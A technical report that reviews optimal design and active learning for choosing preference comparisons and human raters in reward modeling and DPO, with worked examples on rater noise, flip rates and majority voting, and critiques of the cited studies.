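With only one feature, a tie has $z = 0$ and gives no information about the weight $\eta$. Very wide gaps give little, because the answers are nearly certain. A label's information about $\eta$ is $w z^2$, or $w\Delta^2/\eta^2$ in terms of the gap $\Delta$. This is largest when $\Delta \tanh(\Delta/2) = 2$, so the best gap is about 2.40, where 92% of raters choose the better output. With a flip rate of 0.1, the best gap falls to 1.81.

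| Gap | $w\Delta^2$, ε = 0 | Efficiency, ε = 0 | $w\Delta^2$, ε = 0.1 | Efficiency, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.197 | 45% | 0.115 | 63% |
| 1.81 | 0.396 | 90% | 0.183 | 100% |
| 2.40 | 0.439 | 100% | 0.154 | 84% |
| 4.00 | 0.283 | 64% | 0.032 | 17% |

Even with the best choice of pairs, reversals reduce the information per label from 0.439 to 0.183, so a developer needs about 2.4 times as many labels. A developer who ignores reversals and keeps using gaps of 2.40 gets only 16% less information per label than the best gap would give under the same noise conditions.

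This low figure assumes that the developer already knows the true weight. In practice, the developer estimates the weight from the same labels, and a plain Bradley-Terry fit underestimates it when some answers are reversed. At a true gap of 2.40 and a flip rate of 0.1, the fitted gap is only 1.61. A rule that targets a fitted gap of 2.40 will therefore select pairs with a true gap of about 3.6, where efficiency is 29%. The fitted gap can never exceed 2.20 at this flip rate, so the rule will keep selecting wider pairs until the pool has none left. The developer should therefore include the flip rate when fitting the reward model as well as in the selection score.

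Less consistent raters should compare outputs with wider gaps. The best gap for a rater with consistency β is $2.40/\beta$, so a rater with a β of 0.5 should compare outputs with a gap of 4.8. At that gap, a label carries as much information about $\eta$ as a label from a rater with a β of 1 does at 2.40. This kind of inconsistency therefore does not reduce the information per label if the developer knows β and the pool contains pairs with wide enough gaps.

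### Checking whether a design is optimal

A developer who sends out a large batch needs a whole design, meaning a share $\pi_i$ of the labels for each candidate pair. Per label, its information matrix is $M(\pi) = \sum_i \pi_i w_i z_i z_i^\top$. Kiefer and Wolfowitz's theorem makes the best design easy to recognise. If there are $d$ reward weights and the $w_i$ stay fixed at their current estimates, the following statements are equivalent:

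- The design maximises the determinant of $M(\pi)$.
- It minimises the largest value of $w_i\, z_i^\top M(\pi)^{-1} z_i$ over the pool.
- That largest value equals $d$.

The original theorem covers linear models, in which $w$ is constant. Multiplying each $z_i$ by $\sqrt{w_i}$ extends it to the Bradley-Terry model, where D-optimality minimises the largest product of $w$ and the variance rather than the largest variance.

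In the earlier example with 30 labels on accuracy and length pairs, an even split gives both kinds of pair a value of 2, which equals the number of weights, so the design is optimal. With 20 accuracy labels and 10 length labels, the values are 1.5 and 3, so the developer should move some labels to the length pairs. If the largest value is $g$, the design is at least $d/g$ as efficient as the best one. The 20/10 split is therefore at least 67% efficient, and its actual efficiency is 94%.

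In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) extend the theorem to questions in which a rater scores or ranks a list of outputs. They also show that some optimal design uses at most $d(d+1)/2$ different questions. For a simulated test by Han and colleagues with 12 features and 24,000 pairs, this limit is only 78 pairs, each labeled many times. Using so few pairs is risky if raters respond to something the features don't record. With 4,096 features, the limit is about 8.4 million pairs, so it hardly restricts the design.

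### Designs for reward models and for DPO

Mukherjee and colleagues call their method Dope, short for "D-optimal preference elicitation". It solves a convex problem to find the shares that maximise the determinant, then draws questions at random in those proportions. Because it drops the weight $w$, it can fix the design before any labels arrive. In one of their examples, only one question in the pool involves a particular feature. With 1,000 questions, 1,000 random labels will include about one on that question, while the optimal design gives it half the labels. Antoine Scheid and colleagues published a design for linear reward models in the same year. Han and colleagues describe its objective as regret, meaning the reward lost by choosing worse outputs.

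*Reviving The Classics* keeps the weight and applies D-optimality to neural reward models. Each model takes fixed embeddings of the prompt and response as input, and the features for the design come from its last hidden layer. A round has four steps:

1. Draw 500 prompts with 10 responses each, and randomly take 20,000 of the 22,500 possible pairs as candidates.
2. Use the current reward model to compute $z$ and $p$ for every candidate.
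3. Choose a batch of 125 to 1,000 pairs with a large determinant.
4. Collect the labels, retrain the whole network, and return to step 1.

A "past-aware" version adds the information from earlier labels to the matrix in step 3. Each retraining changes the last hidden layer, so this information has to be recomputed with the new features.

Finding the best batch exactly is intractable, so the method starts with the information matrix of the entire pool, calculates for each pair how much the determinant would change if that pair counted slightly less, and selects the pairs with the largest effect. This can go wrong when one direction has few candidates. Suppose a pool contains 5 identical accuracy pairs and 50 identical length pairs, all equally informative per label. Each accuracy pair has ten times the effect of a length pair, so a batch of five consists entirely of accuracy pairs and has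 a determinant of zero. Adding pairs one at a time would give a split of 3 and 2. *Reviving The Classics* also mentions drawing pairs at random in proportion to their effect, which would make about half of this batch length pairs.

In tests with three language models and two datasets, both versions of D-optimality ranked outputs more accurately than the other six methods and varied less between runs. One of the six was the determinant rule without $w$, so the results suggest that the weight is useful. D-optimality also performed better with smaller batches. But existing reward models supplied the labels, so the tests provide little evidence of how well the weight works when human raters are inconsistent.

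Including comparisons between outputs for different prompts made every method more efficient. The Bradley-Terry model allows such comparisons, and a reward model can make them easily, but a person may find it hard to say whether a recipe is better than a piece of code.

Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, derived a D-optimal design for DPO. They assume that the policy's log-probabilities are linear in its last-layer features, apart from a normalising term that cancels within a pair. The implied gap is then $\tau(z^\top\theta - b)$, where $\theta$ contains the policy's weights and $b$ is the log ratio of the probabilities that the reference model gives to the two outputs. The information from a label is $\tau^2 p(1-p)\,zz^\top$. Their algorithm, ADPO, works as follows:

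1. Start with the matrix $M = \gamma I$, where $\gamma$ is a small constant.
2. Fit the policy to the labels collected so far.
3. Among the unlabelled pairs, choose the one with the largest $\tau^2 p(1-p)\, z^\top M^{-1} z$.
4. Collect its label, add the information to $M$, and return to step 2.

To save computing time, Kveton and colleagues refit the policy only when the number of labels doubles, and score 256 randomly chosen candidates at each step. A second version, ADPO+, chooses a subset of pairs that already have labels, so it reduces the computation needed for training but not the number of labels collected.

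The constant $\gamma$ must be chosen carefully because $\tau$ is usually small. With a $\tau$ of 0.1, a label on a tie whose feature difference has length 1 adds only 0.0025 to the matrix. A $\gamma$ of 1 would then count as much as 400 such labels in every direction, so earlier labels would barely affect ADPO's choices for the first few hundred labels.

Kveton and colleagues prove an upper bound on the largest error in any pair's log odds. With $n$ labels, the bound is roughly proportional to $d/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many labels. The result requires a sufficiently diverse pool, partly because ADPO collects at most one label per pair.

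### Whether to label pairs whose order is settled

To avoid spending labels on pairs whose order is already clear, Zhao and Jun propose a greedy rule that chooses the pair with the largest value of

$$\text{half-width of the gap's confidence interval} \;-\; |\text{estimated gap}|.$$

A positive value means the interval contains zero, so the order of the pair is still uncertain. For the two intervals in the first section, 1 to 5 and −0.2 to 0.3, the values are −1 and 0.2, so the rule selects the second pair.

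Zhao and Jun's clearest argument for their rule is an example with $d$ pairs, each differing only in its own feature. All gaps are 1 except the last, which is a small value $g$ (Zhao and Jun call it ε, which in this report means the flip rate). They compare their rule with the one in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, known as APO, which chooses the pair with the widest interval. APO spreads labels almost evenly, so every pair receives about as many as the hardest one requires, and the total number of labels grows as $d/g^2$. Zhao and Jun's rule stops labelling each pair once its order is clear, so its total grows as $d + 1/g^2$. For 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, these expressions are 10,000 and 200, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

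Their proof covers only the widest-interval rule, but greedy D-optimality has the same problem in this example. If a pair has received $t$ labels, its predictive variance $v$ is $1/(w\,t)$, so its score $w\,v$ is $1/t$. The rule therefore always picks the pair with the fewest labels, which splits the labels evenly across pairs.

The example also shows a weakness of Zhao and Jun's goal. As $g$ approaches zero, their rule assigns more and more labels to the last pair, and an exact tie, which their theory excludes, would use up the whole budget. At a gap of 0.01, $1/g^2$ is 10,000 labels for a pair where the wrong choice loses 0.01 of reward. A developer could stop labelling a pair once its interval lies within a chosen tolerance of zero.

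Zhao and Jun's second method chooses a whole design by minimising the largest ratio of predictive variance to squared gap. The leading term in the number of labels it needs is within a constant factor of a lower bound for any method, and that factor depends on the largest gap in the pool. However, the version covered by the guarantee has to collect the labels from its main rounds twice, because the confidence intervals are valid only if earlier answers did not influence the choice of pairs.

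Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on recorded human preferences from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset (HH), using features from a frozen language model. Over 50 runs, it was consistently more accurate on held-out pairs than five baselines, including random selection and D-optimality. D-optimality did well early on but then improved little. An uncertainty rule that picks the pair with the smallest estimated gap started slowly but eventually came close to the greedy rule. Zhao and Jun attribute D-optimality's poor finish to the fact that it ignores the labels it collects. But their formula for this baseline contains the weight $w$, which depends on those labels. If they ran that formula, their explanation is wrong, and if they ran a version without $w$, the test does not show how the weighted version performs.

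They also used the trained reward models to choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, then evaluated the chosen responses with two other reward models. The greedy rule beat every baseline at all three label budgets, but its lead over D-optimality was small, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

The second method also did best in a simulation with 100 pairs, measured by the share of pairs whose order the confidence intervals had settled. This measure is close to the method's own objective. The comparison used 10,048 and 20,000 labels, an average of about 100 and 200 per pair, far more than developers normally collect. The uncertainty rule did much worse because it mostly selected the hard pairs, which all had nearly the same feature difference, so its labels gave little information about the other directions.

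### Designing for the tuned model

If the labels are for tuning a language model, both precise weights and a correct order are only means to that end. Han and colleagues instead derive a design from the quality of the tuned model, measured as its average reward minus the penalty for drifting from the reference model. They prove that, with $n$ labels, the shortfall from the best possible policy is approximately proportional to

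$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I_\pi\, \Sigma^{-1}\big).$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ is the average of $\tau^2 zz^\top$ over the design and measures how much information the chosen pairs provide about each direction. For a linear policy, $I_\pi$ is the covariance of the features of the best policy's outputs for a prompt. It measures how strongly an error in each direction changes the policy's behaviour. The trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) is large if the design provides little information about a direction in which errors strongly affect the policy. Han and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of this form, so no estimator using the same design can do better by more than a constant factor.

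Suppose $I_\pi$ has a value of 9 for accuracy and 1 for length, and each pair differs by one unit in only one of them. Leaving out the constant $\tau^2$, a design that spends a share $q$ of its labels on accuracy has a trace of $9/q + 1/(1-q)$. D-optimality ignores $I_\pi$ and splits the labels evenly, for a trace of 20. The best design spends three quarters of them on accuracy, for a trace of 16. The even split therefore needs 25% more labels to reach the same policy quality. Unlike ordinary A-optimality, this trace criterion does not depend on the units of the features, because $I_\pi$ changes along with $\Sigma$.

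The best policy is unknown before the labels arrive, so Han and colleagues calculate the design from the reference model. They prove that this is nearly optimal if the best policy is close to the reference model. They also bound $w$ by its maximum of 0.25 and then leave it out. The bound is exact at the reference model, where DPO implies a gap of 0 for every pair, and becomes less accurate as tuning moves the policy away and the implied gaps widen.

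In their simulation with 12 features, the design reduced the shortfall by 4–44% compared with Dope, depending on the budget. Neither method uses $w$, so the comparison is a fairly clean test of the new objective. The shortfall is roughly proportional to $1/n$, so the design saves a similar percentage of labels. The shortfall was also 58–61% lower than with *ActiveDPO*, but this comparison is less even because ActiveDPO normally updates its choices as labels arrive, and Han and colleagues ran it in a single batch. Random selection was less efficient than their design at small budgets. In a separate simulation without features, the true rewards were close together, which makes $w$ nearly constant and favors a design that omits it.

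The tests with real language models used two datasets. For film reviews, GPT-2-large generated eight responses to each of 175 prompts, and the design chose one pair per prompt. The baseline used the first two responses, which is equivalent to choosing a random pair because the order of generation is arbitrary. Over 80 runs, the design achieved a better trade-off than the baseline between reward, as measured by a sentiment classifier, and drift.

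The second test is harder to interpret. Han and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on 80,400 or 96,480 selected pairs from the 160,800 in HH, and trained a benchmark model on the same number of pairs from the start of the file. GPT-4.1 preferred responses from the model trained on the selected pairs more often. But the dataset combines helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, so if the file groups them, the benchmark may have had a worse mixture than a random sample of the same size. Each win rate also came from only 500 prompts, so its standard error is about 2 percentage points.

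### Rater noise in the designs

Most of these designs assume that every rater follows the Bradley-Terry model with the same consistency and makes no careless reversals. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is an exception that allows for raters with a systematic bias. The designs also use the label weight $w$ differently, and this determines how badly reversals affect them.

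| Design | What it optimises | Use of $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Determinant | None |
| Han and colleagues | Quality of the tuned policy | None |
| *Reviving The Classics* | Determinant, batch by batch | Yes |
| Kveton and colleagues | Determinant, label by label | Yes |
| APO | Widest interval | Only for past labels |
| Zhao and Jun, greedy rule | Order of every pair | Only for past labels |
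| Du and colleagues | Quality of the tuned policy | Yes |

Designs that leave out $w$ favour large feature differences, which often come with wide reward gaps. In the one-feature example, a design that uses a gap of 4 is 64% efficient with no flips and 17% efficient at a flip rate of 0.1. These designs are therefore most at risk of losing efficiency when raters are careless and the pool contains many clear-cut pairs.

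Including $w$ does not help if it comes from a reward model that ignores reversals. In the example with three pairs, a flip rate of 0.1 would lower the fitted accuracy weight from 2 to between 1.0 and 1.4, depending on the mix of labeled pairs. Pair c's gap would then look much smaller than 4, and its answers would look less predictable. Its score would rise from the correct value of 0.008 to between 0.21 and 0.41, the highest of the three, so D-optimality would choose the same pair as the variance rule. Neither *Reviving The Classics* nor Kveton and colleagues include a flip rate in their formulas.

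Zhao and Jun's rule is less vulnerable because it mostly selects near-ties. Flipping 10% of labels at random shrinks a small fitted gap by 20%, so determining the order takes about 56% more labels. When pairs share features, however, a poor fit on clear-cut pairs can still distort the estimates for close ones.

Du and colleagues combine human labels with labels from language model judges, which may differ systematically from people's preferences. Extra labels cannot remove this error, so their model adds a bias term to the judge's log odds, for example for favoring long replies, and estimates it together with the reward weights. A judge's label is then less informative about human preferences if the reward and the bias would both explain it. If a single reward feature and a single bias feature have a correlation of 0.9 across the chosen pairs, only $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$ of the judge labels'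 apparent information about the reward remains. Du and colleagues therefore choose pairs that separate the two, such as pairs in which the better reply is also shorter, and prioritize the directions that affect the tuned policy.

On Chatbot Arena data with 17 judges, the design lowered the average loss in policy quality by 29.1% compared with a design that had the same objective but no adjustment for bias. This figure measures the benefit of the adjustment, not the improvement over random selection. The method needs earlier examples with both human and judge labels to learn which features might carry the bias. Du and colleagues show that errors in this step can make the adjusted design worse than the unadjusted one.

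## Estimating rater noise, choosing raters and repeating comparisons

Most of the designs described so far take rater noise as given, usually with a β of 1 for everyone and no careless reversals. To do better, a developer has to use some labels to learn about the raters. The developer can ask a rater about a pair that the same rater has already answered, a pair that other raters have answered, or a control pair whose order the developer already knows.

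### What each check measures

If a rater prefers output A with probability $p$ every time, two independent answers agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot replies again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden, and preferred the same reply in 68% of cases. If all the pairs were equally hard, $p$ would be 0.8, so each answer would match the rater's usual choice 80% of the time. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because raters could also answer "about the same", and a switch to that answer apparently counted as a change.

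People who had first called a reply "much better" repeated their choice more often (73.9% of 46 comparisons) than people who had called it "slightly better" (58.6% of 29). The Bradley-Terry model predicts a difference in this direction, but this one is only about 1.4 standard errors. That is weak grounds for discarding the "slightly better" labels, as the researchers did when they tested their reward model. Those labels come mostly from near-ties, where a label gives the most information about the gap between the two replies.

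The order of the outputs in a repeated comparison also matters. Suppose two outputs are equally good and a rater favors whichever is shown first, with log odds of 1. If the rater sees the pair twice in the same order, the answers agree 61% of the time. If the order is reversed the second time, the rater picks the same output only 39% of the time. A rate below 50% is a clear sign of a position habit, whereas repeating the pair in the original order would make the habit look like consistency.

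When different raters label the same pair, their disagreement reflects any differences between them as well as each rater's own inconsistency. Let $p$ now vary from rater to rater, with mean $\bar p$. A rater who answers twice gives conflicting answers with average probability $\mathbb{E}[2p(1-p)]$, and two raters drawn at random conflict with probability $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$. Subtracting the first from the second leaves $2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$, the part of the disagreement that comes from stable differences between raters. In the earlier example, where half of the raters firmly preferred a short reply and half a long one, the same rater conflicts 21% of the time and two random raters conflict 50% of the time, so stable differences account for 29 of the 50 percentage points.

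*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used both checks, although its raters scored how similar two replies were rather than choosing between them. Every repeated score was within one point of the original on a five-point scale, even with the order reversed. Different raters still agreed poorly about similarity of meaning, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Much of the disagreement therefore probably came from raters applying the scale differently, which more careful rating would not remove.

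Control pairs measure how careless raters are. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) sets two requirements for them. The answer has to be nearly certain, because a wrong answer on a near-tie doesn't distinguish a thoughtful rater from one who guesses. The pair also has to look like the others, or raters will pay attention only when they recognise a test. Liu, Cai and colleagues find such pairs by taking those on which an existing reward model is most confident. In most of the six datasets they checked, the model agreed with the human label on over 90% of the tenth of pairs where it was most confident.

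Liu, Cai and colleagues then tested these disguised control pairs on 90 paid raters and compared them with a common alternative, a question containing an instruction such as "Please select the first option". Failing a disguised pair was associated with a larger drop in accuracy on ordinary questions than failing an instructed question. The control pairs can include some that the reward model confidently got wrong, so the researchers suggest that experts filter the list.

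They recommend a few tens to a hundred control pairs, and the error rates given earlier support this. At a gap of 4, an attentive rater errs on 1.8% of pairs, and a careless rater with a flip rate of 0.1 errs on 11.4%. A developer who used 10 control pairs and flagged anyone who made an error would flag 17% of attentive raters and miss 30% of careless ones. With 50 pairs, flagging anyone who made more than three errors would flag about 1% of attentive raters and miss 16% of careless ones.

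| Check | Noise that it picks up | Noise that it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Same rater, same order | Fluctuating perception, careless reversals | Position habits, stable disagreement, shared bias |
| Same rater, reversed order | The same, plus position habits | Stable disagreement, shared bias |
| Different raters | The same, plus stable disagreement | Shared bias |
| Control pairs with expert answers | Careless reversals, and shared bias if the pairs tempt raters into it | Most fluctuation on near-ties |

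Companies often have an expert inspect a sample of each rater's labels. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, argue that this works poorly for preferences, because raters may legitimately differ from the expert. If a rater and an expert prefer opposite replies in a pair, and each picks their favourite 88% of the time, they agree on 21% of labels, while the rater's own repeated labels agree 79% of the time. Liu, Wang and colleagues therefore propose monitoring self-consistency. In their model, raters answer carefully on some pairs and guess at random on the rest. This is equivalent to a flip rate, so guessing on 20% of pairs gives an ε of 0.1. Monitoring self-consistency would not catch a rater who always picks the longer reply, because that rater's labels are perfectly consistent.

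Checks that affect pay also change how raters work. Raters who earn a bonus for passing a test can save effort by staying just above the pass mark, where luck often decides whether they pass. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that the randomness in the bonus then shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ when the test uses $n$ control pairs, whereas it would shrink exponentially if the rater's effort were fixed above the pass mark.

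### Why β has no natural unit

None of these checks can separate β from the reward gap, because the labels depend only on their product. The repeat test above puts that product at about 1.4, and more repeats would only make the estimate more precise.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a model like Thurstone's, in which each output has a mean reward $r$ and its own standard deviation $s$. The chance of preferring output A to output B depends only on the difference between their means divided by their combined standard deviation. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number therefore leaves every prediction unchanged, so labeling more pairs cannot determine their scale.

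Their solution is to collect judgements of single outputs as well. Raters say whether an output clears a low bar $\tau_1$ and a high bar $\tau_2$. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the shares of judgements that clear each bar, and let $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$ be the corresponding points on the normal curve. Then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1.$$

With the bars at 0 and 1, if 84% of judgements place an output above the low bar and 50% place it above the high one, its mean and standard deviation are both 1. If the shares are 69% and 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. One bar would not be enough to find both values, because 84% above 0 would also fit a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2.

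The distance between the bars becomes the unit of reward, so the anchors are only as reliable as the judgements used to set them. Existing preference datasets rarely include such judgements, and Fang and colleagues created them using scores from other reward models or language model judges. A standard deviation learned from these scores may partly measure how the scores vary across similar outputs rather than how much people disagree.

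The missing unit does little harm when choosing comparisons by D-optimality. Doubling every β and halving the reward weights multiplies the information from every candidate by four, so the ranking of candidates stays the same, apart from the effect of the prior term. Only the ratios between raters' β values matter, and these can be estimated from the labels. The unit does matter when a developer compares two periods. If every rater is half as consistent in June as in March, the labels look the same as if all the reward gaps had halved. Repeating some of the March pairs in June would distinguish the two explanations, because the reward gaps in those pairs have not changed.

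### What estimates for public datasets measure

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the share of noisy labels in five public datasets.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Examples | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
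| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

HH-RLHF is the Anthropic dataset that earlier sections called HH. Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab to check the labels instead of having people judge these examples again. Cleanlab compares each label with the prediction of a classifier trained on other examples, and flags the label if the classifier predicts a different one with enough confidence. The 39% for HH is therefore the share of labels that conflicted with a particular classifier's confident predictions.

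The way the examples are set up probably inflates this figure. Pan and colleagues train reward models on single responses, and 321,600 is exactly twice the number of pairs in HH, so the classifier apparently had to predict from a response alone whether it was the preferred one. This would be difficult even with perfect labels. Suppose the better response in each pair always wins, and the classifier has every response's true score. A response that is better than 60% of all responses wins 60% of its comparisons, so the best prediction for it is wrong 40% of the time. Averaged over all responses, the best possible prediction is wrong 25% of the time, even though every label is correct. The three datasets with low estimates contain ratings of individual responses, which a classifier can predict without the alternative. The difference between 1% and 48% may therefore reflect the format of the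 data more than the care of the raters.

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) cites three early RLHF papers in which raters and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. Even if every disagreement were a mistake, each person's error rate would be lower than that, because either person could have made the mistake. If two people each err independently with probability $e$, they disagree with probability $2e(1-e)$, so those disagreement rates correspond to error rates of 13% to 24%.

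The answer options also affect how often raters disagree. Human raters in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) compared research ideas and could declare a tie. They gave the same answer only 44% of the time, but most disagreements were between a preference and a tie, and raters preferred opposite ideas in only 10% of cases. If they had been forced to choose, many of the ties would have become random choices, and some of those would have looked like contradictions.

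Raters can disagree without either making an error, because a pair may have no single right answer or the raters may have other reasons to differ. Two careful raters should often disagree on a near-tie.

### Choosing the rater along with the pair

Once a developer has estimates of β, the D-optimal score can cover both choices. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, score every combination of a pair and a rater by how much its label would raise the determinant of the information matrix. A label from a rater with consistency β contributes

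$$\beta^2\,\sigma'(\beta\Delta)\,zz^\top,$$

where $\Delta$ is the pair's reward gap, $z$ its feature difference and $\sigma'$ the slope of the logistic function. The developer collects the label with the highest score, refits the reward weights and repeats. Liu, Shi and Sun let β depend on the topic too, because a lawyer may be a consistent judge of legal answers and an inconsistent judge of code.

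A less consistent rater is sometimes the better choice. The table gives $\beta^2\sigma'(\beta\Delta)$, the information one label provides about the size of the gap $\Delta$.

| Reward gap | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 | 0.250 | **1.000** |
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.197 | **0.420** |
| 2 | 0.049 | **0.105** | 0.071 |
| 3 | 0.037 | **0.045** | 0.010 |
| 4 | **0.026** | 0.018 | 0.001 |

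At a tie, the rater with a β of 2 provides 16 times as much information as the rater with a β of 0.5. The two are equally informative at a gap of about 2.2, and at a gap of 3 the less consistent rater provides nearly four times as much information as the other. At that gap, the consistent rater picks the better output 99.8% of the time and the other rater picks it 82% of the time, so the consistent rater gives too few dissenting answers to estimate the gap accurately.

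This advantage applies only to estimating the size of the gap. A developer who only needs to know which output is better should always ask the consistent rater, whose single answer is nearly conclusive. The advantage also depends on the weaker rater's mistakes following the Bradley-Terry curve. If that rater also reverses a fifth of all answers at random, the information at a gap of 3 drops from 0.037 to 0.009, slightly below the consistent rater's. Liu, Shi and Sun conclude from their theorem that developers should not send legal questions only to legal experts. That would be good advice if non-lawyers made more mistakes on close comparisons than on clear ones, but not if a confident but wrong answer misled them all.

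For large reward models, consistent raters are probably the better choice most of the time. A reward model can have thousands of features, but the reward gap depends on only one weighted combination of them. D-optimality also requires information about all the other combinations. Pairs that differ only in those other combinations are ties, and rater consistency matters most for ties.

#### Simulated tests

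Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, had already found that less consistent raters can be more informative. Their rule keeps a probability distribution over the reward weights and picks the rater whose answer should, on average, bring it closest to the true weights. They tested the rule in a simulated task with restaurants described by three features and 21 raters with β values from 0 to 4. It learned the weights faster than strategies that always asked the most consistent rater, asked one at random, or always asked a rater with a β of 1. It began with highly consistent raters and moved to less consistent ones as it learned, because refining the size of a preference is useful only once its direction is known.

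Barnett and colleagues chose pairs at random, whereas Liu, Shi and Sun tested choosing pairs and raters together. In their main simulation, with five reward weights, 20 raters and 1,000 labels, the average distance between the estimated and true weights was 3.30 with random selection. Choosing only the raters reduced it to 2.16, choosing only the pairs to 1.48, and choosing both to 1.25. However, the true weights have a length of only 1.12, so setting every estimated weight to zero would have given a smaller error than any of these methods. The test supports the ranking of the methods but does not show that any of them learned the weights well.

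Liu, Shi and Sun also tested the joint rule with wrong β values. It still worked well when they added random amounts of up to 3 to values between 0 and 2, but they didn't test underestimates. They also describe the errors as affecting the selection step, so the test provides little evidence about a reward model fitted with wrong values.

Freedman and colleagues include the cost of each rater in the decision. At every step, their system either acts on what it knows or chooses a rater and pays for another answer. In their simulated test, the system recommends conferences to a student on the advice of three professors with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. A system that could choose the professor did much better than one that got a professor at random, as expected when two of the three answer almost at random. Freedman and colleagues remark that the professor with a β of 0.01 can sometimes be more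 informative than the one with a β of 50. This follows from the formula, but at a gap of 3, estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.5 would take about 160,000 answers from the professor with a β of 0.01.

Price does affect the choice among more realistic raters. When two items are tied, an expert who is twice as consistent as a crowdworker provides four times the information, so the expert is worth hiring at up to four times the price. When the gap is 1 and the expert and crowdworker have β values of 2 and 1, the expert provides only 2.1 times the information.

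#### A test on recorded preferences

Liu, Shi and Sun also applied their rule to PRISM, which records who gave each score. They turned the scores into 42,306 comparisons, sorted the raters into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics, and estimated a β for each combination. With a budget of 5,000 labels, the joint rule produced the most accurate reward models. They then used each reward model to pick one of the two to four recorded responses to every question. The responses picked by the joint rule's model had an average human score of 69.7 out of 100, compared with 68.7 for random selection. With larger batches, the averages were 69.8 and 69.3.

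The parts of the rule behaved differently here than in the simulation. Choosing only the pairs gave 68.4 with both batch sizes, which is worse than random selection, while choosing only the raters gave 69.3 and 69.1. Choosing both still did best, but the differences show that simulations alone are not enough to judge a selection rule.

The β values are uncertain. If β is 1, the most informative reward gap for estimating it is about 2.4, and even 50 labels on pairs known to have that gap would leave a standard error of 0.21. PRISM has about 137 comparisons for each combination of group and topic, but their gaps are unknown and many are small. A rule that favours high β values will therefore favour some groups whose estimates are high by chance. Liu, Shi and Sun also set β to 1 for all 14 groups in the first topic to fix the unit of reward. Fixing one value would have been enough, and fixing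 all 14 assumes that every group is equally consistent on that topic. The budget of 5,000 excludes the labels used to estimate β, so the test does not measure the total number of labels needed.

### Repeats or new pairs

In the Bradley-Terry model with the right features, a second label on a pair adds the same matrix $w\,zz^\top$ to the information matrix as the first. It increases the determinant by less, because the first label has already reduced the uncertainty in that direction. But a label on a new pair with the same feature difference would increase it by the same amount as the repeat. D-optimality therefore gives a pair no advantage just for being new.

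The answer changes when the features miss something, because only new pairs average out that error. Suppose each pair's true gap is the model's prediction plus an unrecorded part with variance $s^2$, all the pairs are near-ties, and each gets $n$ labels. The information about the reward weights from a fixed total number of labels is then roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n s^2 + 4}.$$

If $s^2$ is 0, repeated labels yield as much information as labels on new pairs. If $s^2$ is 1, three labels per pair yield 29% less information than one label each on three times as many pairs, and if it is 4, they yield half as much. A flexible model, such as a Gaussian process or a fully trainable network, also benefits from new pairs because it has more to learn about the regions between the pairs in its training data.

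Repeating comparisons becomes valuable when the developer has to estimate rater noise. With one label per pair, a surprising answer could mean that the rater slipped, that raters are split, or that the reward model is wrong about the pair. A few more labels on the same pair help to separate these explanations. Measuring the noise of a whole group takes fairly few labels. If raters make the same choice 68% of the time when they see a pair again, about 540 repeated pairs give that rate a standard error of 2 percentage points. Measuring each rater's noise takes far more. The MultiPref dataset, as *ResponseRank* (2025) describes it, has 227 raters, so 50 repeats for each would take over 11,000 labels. MultiPref instead has four labels on every pair, two from people with a graduate degree in the subject and two from crowdworkers. These labels measure disagreement between raters but not how consistent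 each rater is.

Developers who want to use repeated comparisons as training data should send them to new raters, because a rater who remembers their earlier answer may give it again, which adds no information.

#### Keeping every vote or taking the majority

Many datasets combine several labels into one by majority vote. If three independent raters each pick the better output 70% of the time, the majority picks it with probability

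$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 78.4\%.$$

A majority label from three votes is more accurate than a single label, but it takes three labels to produce and doesn't record whether the vote was 3–0 or 2–1. It keeps 75% of the three votes' Fisher information about the gap if the pair is a tie, 66% if raters are right 70% of the time, and 37% if they are right 88% of the time (a gap of 2). The loss grows with the gap because the majority label discards the rare dissenting votes.

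Majority labels also exaggerate gaps. A success rate of 70% corresponds to a gap of 0.85, and 78.4% to 1.29. A reward model fitted to the majority labels as if each came from one rater would therefore overstate this gap by about half, and tuning would push the language model further than the raters' preferences justify.

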